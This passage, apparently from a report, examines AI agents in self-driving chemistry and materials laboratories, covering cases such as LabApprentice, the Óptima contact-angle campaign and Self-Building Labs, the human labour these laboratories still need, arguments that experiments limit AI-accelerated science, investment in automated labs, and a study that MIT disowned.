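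Another approach is to check every step with the laboratory's ordinary instruments. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent that controls a robot arm. After each step, the agent records the presumed result and checks it against a balance, a camera or another instrument. During a four-hour run to make conductive gels, camera images showed that a lid the arm was supposed to be holding was still on the bench. The arm picked it up and the run continued.

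Sensor drift is harder to notice because each reading looks plausible. A laboratory can detect it by measuring the same reference sample at regular intervals. If every twelfth sample is a reference, for example, the checks use about 8% of the throughput, and a sudden shift puts at most 11 results in doubt.

### The contact-angle campaign of La Agente Óptima

Óptima's contact-angle campaign shows how a measurement fault can misdirect a planner. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets a surface, and it is smaller when the liquid spreads more. Müller and colleagues asked for a mixture of ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle of 65 ± 1 degrees. The RAISE robot prepared the mixtures and measured the contact angles of their droplets from camera images.

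Óptima's first program recorded an angle of 180 degrees, the worst possible result, whenever an experiment gave no reading. This happened three times. One recipe called for 60% ethanol, but the robot could reach only about 50% with its stock solutions. The other two contained 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best recipes so far, and failed only because the software could not read the images. The false values made this promising region look bad. The eight suggestions after the impossible recipe all contained less than 20% ethanol.

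A person traced the failed readings to a backlight that had shifted slightly, which prevented the software from finding the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this, but when it reviewed the results, it distinguished missing readings from bad ones. It proposed restarting the search with the 18 valid results, repeating any failed measurement up to twice, and leaving the result blank if it still failed. The operator approved, and the planner ran five more experiments without a failed reading.

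The agent had therefore corrected a record-keeping error in its own system, while a person diagnosed the equipment fault. The agent could hardly have found the shifted light, because it received only a missing value. Because the five readings succeeded, the campaign never tested the new rule for failures.

The best angle fell from 71.4 degrees at the start to 68.1. With time for one more experiment, the agent chose the highest possible share of ethanol and the amount of SDS that had worked best. This gave 67.8 degrees, still 1.8 degrees above the target range. Because the robot could add no more ethanol, the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65 degrees. It recommended repeating the measurements and then changing the ingredients. The ethanol limit was a sensible reason to stop, but the last experiment was a single measurement with one amount of SDS, so it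 does not prove the target was out of reach.

The session lasted 2 hours 38 minutes and produced roughly 30 measurements. At RAISE's usual rate of one measurement a minute, they would have taken half an hour.

### The work that remains for people

In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues divide the people involved in a self-driving laboratory into developers, who build it; technicians, who monitor, repair, recalibrate and restock it; and users, who choose the questions and analyse the data. They point out that descriptions of a loop as "closed" often leave out restocking and maintenance.

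Xu and colleagues report that one workflow with a mobile robot and ordinary laboratory instruments took more than a year to develop and debug. Such delays come partly from connecting equipment made by different manufacturers. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for laboratories, notes that each new device often needs its own driver and extra code to connect it to the other equipment.

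To set up a campaign, someone has to define the goal, the allowed ingredients and their limits, and then load the machine. Software can now write much of the campaign program, but a person may still have to check it. The operator sent Óptima 11 messages during the contact-angle session.

A droplet reactor described by Volk and Abolhasani could run for a month without cleaning, but one of its ingredients decomposed within two days, so someone had to prepare a fresh batch about 15 times a month. They therefore report an unassisted lifetime of two days and an assisted lifetime of up to one month. Claiming a month's continuous operation without giving the shorter figure would be misleading. Technicians also have to recalibrate instruments when parts change. Xu's team, for instance, calibrated the new conductivity cells before making the gels.

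Óptima's five-day flow campaign kept the platform busy for 34 of 128 hours (27%). The platform was idle mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. Even without that stop, it would have been busy only 41% of the time.

### Self-Building Labs

Language-model agents may also take over some of the work of building a laboratory. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto system in which agents based on GPT-6 Astra add capabilities that an experiment needs and the laboratory lacks. People supply the goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the equipment's software.

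The agents first build a digital twin, a virtual model of the equipment that they update with data from the real machines. They look for an existing 3D model of each device or build one from photographs and manuals. A camera on the robot's wrist helps them correct the devices' positions. The virtual devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agents can try out a workflow before moving anything in the laboratory. They also write missing control software, such as an interface for continuously adjusting the robot arm's joints.

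For a physical test, the system prepared cadmium sulfide quantum dots in a 96-well plate. It wrote and checked a 236-command program for the pipetting robot. A robot arm then moved the plate in 19 stages, taking it to a sealing machine, changing its grip and placing it in an optical reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and tracked the light from each well. The wells covered 48 combinations of acidity and ingredient ratios, and the brightest were among the least acidic.

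People gave the system its initial information, prepared the stock solutions, and pipetted them into the plate from which the robot drew its liquids. They also approved the plan and had to approve the agents' trial and error on real equipment, and an operator could stop the workflow at any time. The published test covers one plate designed in advance. It shows that the agents could assemble a working procedure, but not how reliably that procedure would run or whether it could improve a material over many cycles.

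The robot could often carry a plate along a route planned in the digital twin without further adjustment. But gripping the plate and inserting it into a device required millimetre precision, and small errors in the digital twin could make these movements fail. The arm therefore used its camera and force sensor. It lowered the plate until the sensor detected contact, moved it sideways, and continued when the force dropped. The agents used similar feedback to learn to open the spring-loaded drawer of a chromatography instrument designed for manual use.

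The language-model agents' cycles of reasoning, coding and trying a movement were too slow for a chemical experiment, so once a movement worked repeatedly, the system saved it as an ordinary program that could run without the language model. An agent took over again only if something unexpected happened.

On RoboChem-Flex, the low-cost flow platform, the agents built a digital twin and a model of 28 liquid channels in about 90 minutes. That speed is promising, but the platform already existed, and the agents had its published documentation. They needed an operator's help to find how far a needle should descend into a vial, which the cameras could not show. People also had to settle some disagreements between agents. Bai and colleagues demonstrated transport between workstations and across a multi-storey building only in simulation.

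A digital twin also needs upkeep. Canty and colleagues warn that such models gradually drift from the real system. *UniLabOS* can use a twin to check for collisions before it sends commands to the equipment, but the check can miss a bottle that someone has moved since the twin was last updated. Some devices in the Toronto work also failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell failure from success.

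### How to tell whether human work is falling

The useful measure is the number of human hours per valid experiment:

H = B/N + S/n + C.

B is the time spent building the platform, and N is the number of valid experiments it produces in its lifetime. S is the set-up time for a campaign of n valid experiments, and C is the time spent per valid experiment on supervision, restocking, calibration, repair and checking.

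Suppose, for illustration, that a platform takes 2,000 hours to build and produces 10,000 valid experiments. Each campaign of 500 experiments takes 50 hours to set up, and the remaining work takes two hours a day for 40 experiments. Each experiment then requires 12 minutes of building, 6 of set-up and 3 of remaining work, or 21 minutes in total. If the laboratory has to rebuild the platform after only 2,000 experiments, the total rises to 69 minutes. Halving the build time would save 6 minutes per experiment in the first case and 30 in the second, so agents that build equipment and procedures would help most in laboratories that often change what they do.

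To show that H is falling, a laboratory would have to log everyone's hours over several new tasks, including night-time repairs, failed attempts and time spent reviewing the agents' work. It would also need a baseline, such as the hours required when specialists build the same workflow or when agents start without saved skills. Without a baseline, the hours might fall only because the later tasks were easier.

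Xu and colleagues made part of this comparison with an agent that saved its programs and notes after each run. From the first to the last run of each repeated task, the combined time of agent and robot fell by 22% to 59%. One pouring task took about 10 minutes with saved skills and 23 minutes without them, but each condition was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

These times exclude the work of the operator, who refilled containers, exchanged vessels, changed cables and assessed the results. If that person still has to stay beside the robot, a faster agent saves less human time than the percentages suggest. The team logged the agent's requests for help, which is a good start towards counting human hours. Bai and colleagues say they still have to measure reductions in engineering effort and human intervention. They could record the human hours needed for the quantum-dot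 workflow and then for several different workflows that reuse its skills.

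## What the limits imply for AI-accelerated science

AI is making the intellectual work of research much easier. How much this speeds up chemistry and materials science depends on how much they still need physical experiments. Many researchers expect experiments to limit the speed of progress, and they are probably right. But better planning, simulation and measurement could make the speed-up several times larger than a simple version of their argument implies.

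### The argument that experiments will set the pace

DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, assumes that machines become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can do, and asks what would then hold science back. DeBardeleben expects hypotheses, software and analyses to become abundant while experiments and well-supported conclusions stay scarce.

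For chemistry and materials science, the argument is that AI makes reasoning fast and inexpensive, but researchers still have to make and test a new material or molecule because reasoning alone can't establish how it will behave. This work costs money and takes a minimum amount of time, such as the hours that atoms need to diffuse through a solid. By Amdahl's law, the whole field therefore speeds up by less than the reasoning does.

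There is good evidence that AI is making reasoning faster and more plentiful. DeBardeleben cites internal measurements from OpenAI showing that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Blekhman describes two biomedical systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that reviewed literature, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, where a research team would typically need weeks or months.

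The gains are much smaller where scientists work with their hands. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists analysed about 207,000 research sessions and modelled how AI might raise scientific output. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except physical work. The economists offer these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

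As a rough guide, Amdahl's law implies that a 16-fold gain in productivity is possible only if AI leaves no more than about 6% of the original work untouched. A chemist who spends 40% of the time on physical tasks (an illustrative figure) could become at most 2.5 times as productive, unless AI also reduced the physical work.

### Why mathematics can move faster

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof almost instantly if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program that can check candidates this quickly and cheaply can usefully generate huge numbers of them, even if most are bad. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts this fast checking with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

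DeBardeleben gives the example of a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. The table covers 126 combinations of these limits. Between the start of 2026 and 7 October, researchers replaced 192 records across 80 of these combinations. The increase in new records coincided with the arrival of AI systems that search for such results, but the table's history is incomplete, so this does not prove that AI caused it.

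Thinking is also easy to divide among many machines. In September 2026, OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The work took about 88 hours, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, they did about 100 years of work in less than four days. That many agents could not shorten the illustrative 83-day battery test described earlier.

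Mathematics also has delays. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but mathematicians still have to review the others and fit the results into what they already know. This can take a long time, but more reviewers or better software would shorten it, which isn't true of the time a battery takes to age.

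### Better reasoning needs fewer experiments

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that a scientist who reasons better may need fewer experiments, so abundant AI reasoning can also save laboratory time. Even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could manage, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

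Protein design gives some evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, reports that Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If the targets are equally difficult, a laboratory would need to test about three to five designs per success instead of seven to ten.

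The saving in time is smaller than the saving in designs, because laboratories test many designs together and each batch still takes weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory tests ten designs at once and their chances of success are independent. If the success rate rises from 12.5% to 28%, the chance that all ten fail and the laboratory needs another batch falls from 26% to 4%. The average number of batches needed falls by about a quarter, from 1.36 to 1.04, while the number of designs needed per success falls by more than half.

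There is also a mathematical limit to how many experiments better reasoning can save. Suppose 1,000 explanations of a result are equally likely, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying the right explanation takes about ten experiments (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), however well the planner chooses them. If the planner could rule out 900 of the explanations from the literature alone, it would still need about seven experiments. Richer measurements help more, because a full spectrum can distinguish between many explanations at once.

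DeBardeleben considers the same objection and replies, "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." This is right, but it shows only that the number of experiments can't fall to zero. In fields where researchers now make hundreds of samples to find one good one, the number could still fall a lot.

Choosing experiments well also becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, told R&D World that the main limit is starting to shift from doing experiments to deciding which ones to do. DeBardeleben warns that experiments that each look sensible can all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

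### Simulators, parallel laboratories and quick proxies

A simulator can replace a test when its error is small compared with the safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a coolant has to stay stable up to 100 °C and the simulator's predictions have a standard error of 10 °C. If the predicted limit is 130 °C, the coolant has only about a 0.1% chance of failing, and the laboratory could reasonably skip an early test. If the predicted limit is 105 °C, the chance is about 31%, and the laboratory needs to measure the limit.

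Researchers have to estimate a simulation's error from earlier experiments on similar materials. The estimate is therefore least certain for materials unlike any they have tested, which are often the ones they most want to find. Simulation can still rule out many poor candidates among these materials, even if the screen's precision is modest. DeBardeleben points out that old measurements become more valuable as the use of simulation grows, because they show where a model is reliable.

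Money can buy more laboratories and more experiments. At $300 per experiment, the illustrative price used earlier for testing crystals, $100 million would pay for about 330,000 experiments. If the experiments don't depend on each other, ten identical laboratories can finish them in a tenth of the time one would take. But if each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, extra laboratories can run more experiments in each round without making the round shorter.

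Some experiments are also hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise samples, procedures and instruments. Much of chemistry and materials science meets that condition better than fieldwork or animal studies do.

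Quick proxies, such as early prediction of battery lifetime, shorten the wait for each result, but the best candidates still have to pass the slow test at the end. The table compares the four improvements.

| Improvement | Number of tests | Latency of each test | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Falls | Same | Same |
| Better simulators | Falls | Same | Same |
| More laboratories | Same or higher | Same | Rises |
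| Quick proxies | May rise if they are noisy | Falls | Usually rises |

A project can combine several of these improvements. Without them, the two-year project below consists of 12 months of thinking and analysis, ten month-long experimental rounds, and a two-month ageing test. The figures are illustrative and in months, and each column keeps the improvements from the previous one.

| Stage (illustrative) | At the start | Thinking 100 times faster | Four rounds instead of ten | A week per round |
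|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and analysis | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experimental rounds | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Ageing test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

Making the thinking 100 times faster only doubles the speed of the project. If the choices are also better and the tests quicker, the project becomes nearly eight times as fast, and the ageing test then takes almost two-thirds of the time. Counting only the hours saved on thinking would therefore underestimate the gain by a factor of almost four.

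### Where the main positions differ

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the argument. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. The limits he discusses include the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He applies the limit on speed to materials science as well as to experiments on cells and animals.

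Amodei nevertheless expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on live animals. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That would be a tenfold acceleration, achieved with millions of AI systems each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even in this very optimistic forecast, which depends on inventions that nobody has made yet, science speeds up much less than reasoning.

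Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but useful applications and changes in how organisations work take decades. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their factories around it.

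In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that science as a whole may not benefit even if individual scientists do. If science already produces more papers than researchers can absorb, producing more would do little to speed progress. The dispute over the A-Lab's materials fits this concern, since a 17-day campaign led to more than two years of checking and argument. The concern applies less to a company that tests a material for its own use, because the company can act on the result without waiting for other researchers to accept it.

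Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, is much more optimistic, telling Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them." Ceder's team wants to find better materials and learn whether an AI can act like a scientist. The remark is worth taking seriously because Ceder has run such a laboratory for three years, but it includes no figure or date to check.

King thinks machines can already perform the separate components of science, and that the remaining problem is combining them. King supports the goal of building an AI system that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and considers progress towards it ahead of schedule. Combining the components would remove much of the waiting between steps, but would not by itself shorten a reaction or an ageing test.

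The companies that build large automated laboratories agree that AI needs physical tests. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the researchers behind GNoME. According to 机器之心, Fedus argues that even a superintelligent system with all of human knowledge would be left with several possible accounts of the world, and that only experiments could show which is true.

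Fedus also considers the published record a poor substitute for a laboratory. Two groups may get different results from the same experiment, papers leave out important details, and hardly anyone publishes failures. Periodic therefore combines language models and physical simulation with its own high-throughput laboratory in Menlo Park, California. It chose materials partly because the experiments are relatively quick and many materials already have good simulators.

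Lila Sciences, which calls its automated laboratories AI Science Factories, makes a similar case for chemistry, materials and biology. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, believes that AI models can't truly understand science until they can design, run and learn from real experiments, according to a profile by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Huerta and colleagues, who include a Lila scientist, write that Lila's system has already found better catalysts for making hydrogen, as well as mRNA therapies that outperform existing commercial candidates. They give no measurements or timings, so readers can't tell how much faster Lila works than an ordinary laboratory.

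These companies' experience suggests that experiments are not always the bottleneck. Soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers said they could not make sense of all the data and needed help. Fedus calls this an intelligence bottleneck. Huerta and colleagues expect a similar shift across chemistry, with the slowest step moving from generating data to integrating different kinds of knowledge.

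In a laboratory with enough parallel equipment, analysis can therefore hold up the work again. Slow analysis should be easier to fix than a slow experiment if AI reasoning keeps getting cheaper. In September 2026, Periodic released Neon, a model trained on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. If such models can also tell ordered crystals from disordered ones, they would shorten the checking that delayed the A-Lab, though X-ray data don't always contain enough information to distinguish the two.

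### What investors are paying for

Investors have put large sums into automated laboratories. Periodic raised $300 million in its first round in 2025, from backers including the venture-capital firm a16z, the chipmaker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Lila announced $200 million in seed capital in *Join Our Mission* (von Maltzahn, 2025), after about three years of work inside the investment firm Flagship Pioneering. Six months later it raised another $235 million at a valuation of about $1.23 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). Lila planned to use the money for more and larger laboratories.

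Those three rounds total $735 million. They show that investors expect automated laboratories to become valuable, but not that the laboratories have shortened the path to a useful material. A small chance of a very large success can justify an investment, so a high valuation doesn't mean investors think success is likely. Lila Sciences' *Announcing the Close of Our Series A* mentions investors with more than $2 trillion in assets under management, but they invested far less than that in Lila.

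In December 2026, Amazon announced Discovery Labs, a programme of up to $100 million in which Amazon researchers will use Lila Sciences' AI and robotic laboratories. Amazon will pay the money to Lila to use its platform, according to *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. An order from a customer with specific problems is better evidence of demand than an investment. However, Lila uses AWS as its main cloud provider, so each company is the other's customer.

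Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) lists the programme's first four goals: data-centre cooling that uses less energy, lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and a way to deal with tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon plans to offer the system to other companies from the second half of 2027.

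Amazon's Discovery Labs has set a demanding standard: it will count a material as a discovery only when it works in the real world. A coolant, for instance, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. Amazon says materials often pass a laboratory test and then fail in use because they cost too much, wear out quickly or can't be made in large quantities. It has so far announced only a budget and a plan, but the programme could provide evidence the field badly needs if Amazon publishes how many candidates pass and how long they take.

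### From discovery to use

After discovery, a company has to learn to make the material in large quantities at an acceptable price (scale-up). Customers then test whether it lasts in their products (qualification). Some uses also require a regulator's approval.

Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes 2 years, scale-up 3, qualification 4 and approval 1, for a total of 10 years. Making discovery ten times faster would cut it to 0.2 years and the total to 8.2, so the whole path would be only 1.22 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years, the same total as halving the qualification time.

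Ceramic composites in jet engines show how long the later stages can be. General Electric worked on these materials for decades because they are lighter than metal alloys and withstand more heat. It placed one around the turbine blades of the LEAP, an airliner engine that its joint venture CFM International launched in 2008. CFM first ran a complete engine in September 2013. American and European regulators certified it in November 2015, and it entered airline service in August 2016.

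The engine took eight years to get from launch to its first commercial flights, including more than two years from its first run to certification. The composite was only one of many new parts, so it did not account for all of this time. But even if an AI had found the same composite in an afternoon, the engine would still have needed testing. Materials for less dangerous uses, such as packaging, can reach the market much sooner.

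Faster discovery matters more if candidates often fail later. In the illustrative ten-year path, suppose half of all candidates fail at the end of scale-up and the company must restart from discovery each time. On average it needs two attempts of 5 years each, followed by 5 years of qualification and approval, for a total of 15 years. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total to 11.4 years.

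Choosing better candidates would help about as much as choosing them faster. If discovery still took two years but 80% of its candidates survived scale-up, the average would be 11.25 years. With faster discovery as well, it would be 9 years. A laboratory that tests early for cost, durability and ease of manufacture may therefore be more useful than one that finds promising samples faster. Amazon's plan to combine design and testing in one process is sensible for this reason.

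Several discoveries can also go through the later stages at the same time. A company with ten good candidate materials might bring all ten to market in the tenth year, instead of just one, if it can pay for the extra factories and tests. This increases the number of new materials without shortening the time each one takes. Forecasters who predict faster science should therefore state whether they mean shorter waits or more discoveries per year.

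### What scientists report

The best recent evidence on how AI affects research as a whole comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, studied 15 million interactions with the Gemini chatbot and more than 2,600 specialised AI models. It also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research.

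About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. One would expect these answers if AI speeds up thinking more than testing.

Science can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test them all, and now has 20 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by eight ideas a month, although it tests 20% more than before. If it also chooses the best 12 of the 20, the gain is larger. To tell whether progress has accelerated, one would need to know how many ideas scientists test and how many turn out to be right.

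Checking AI output takes up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

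Hall notes that the researchers recruited the survey's participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists also estimated their own savings, and because they came from many fields, the averages are a poor guide to chemistry and materials science. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well.

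Scientists expect more from AI than these results show. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, who probably think better of AI than most scientists do. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The respondents may well be right, but they were mostly using AI for work that does not involve experiments.

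### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a study seemed to provide the missing evidence from inside a materials laboratory. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported large gains in discovery after a big company gave its materials scientists an AI tool. The study attracted wide attention because he claimed to have measured research output and not just scientists' opinions.

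On 16 May 2025, MIT announced after an internal review that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and no confidence in the truth of the research. It concluded that the paper should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the study, now carries a note about MIT's decision.

MIT's statement casts doubt on the study's data themselves, so reanalysing them cannot make the results reliable. This rules out using the study's figures, even as a rough estimate or an upper limit. It also rules out using the findings about which scientists gained most and how the tool affected their job satisfaction.

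Some articles and forecasts from before May 2025 still repeat those figures, often without naming the study. Readers who find an exact percentage for the effect of AI on discoveries at a large materials company should trace it to its source before relying on it. A sound replacement study would compare similar research groups with and without the AI tools, and follow their materials until independent laboratories had confirmed them and customers had started using them.
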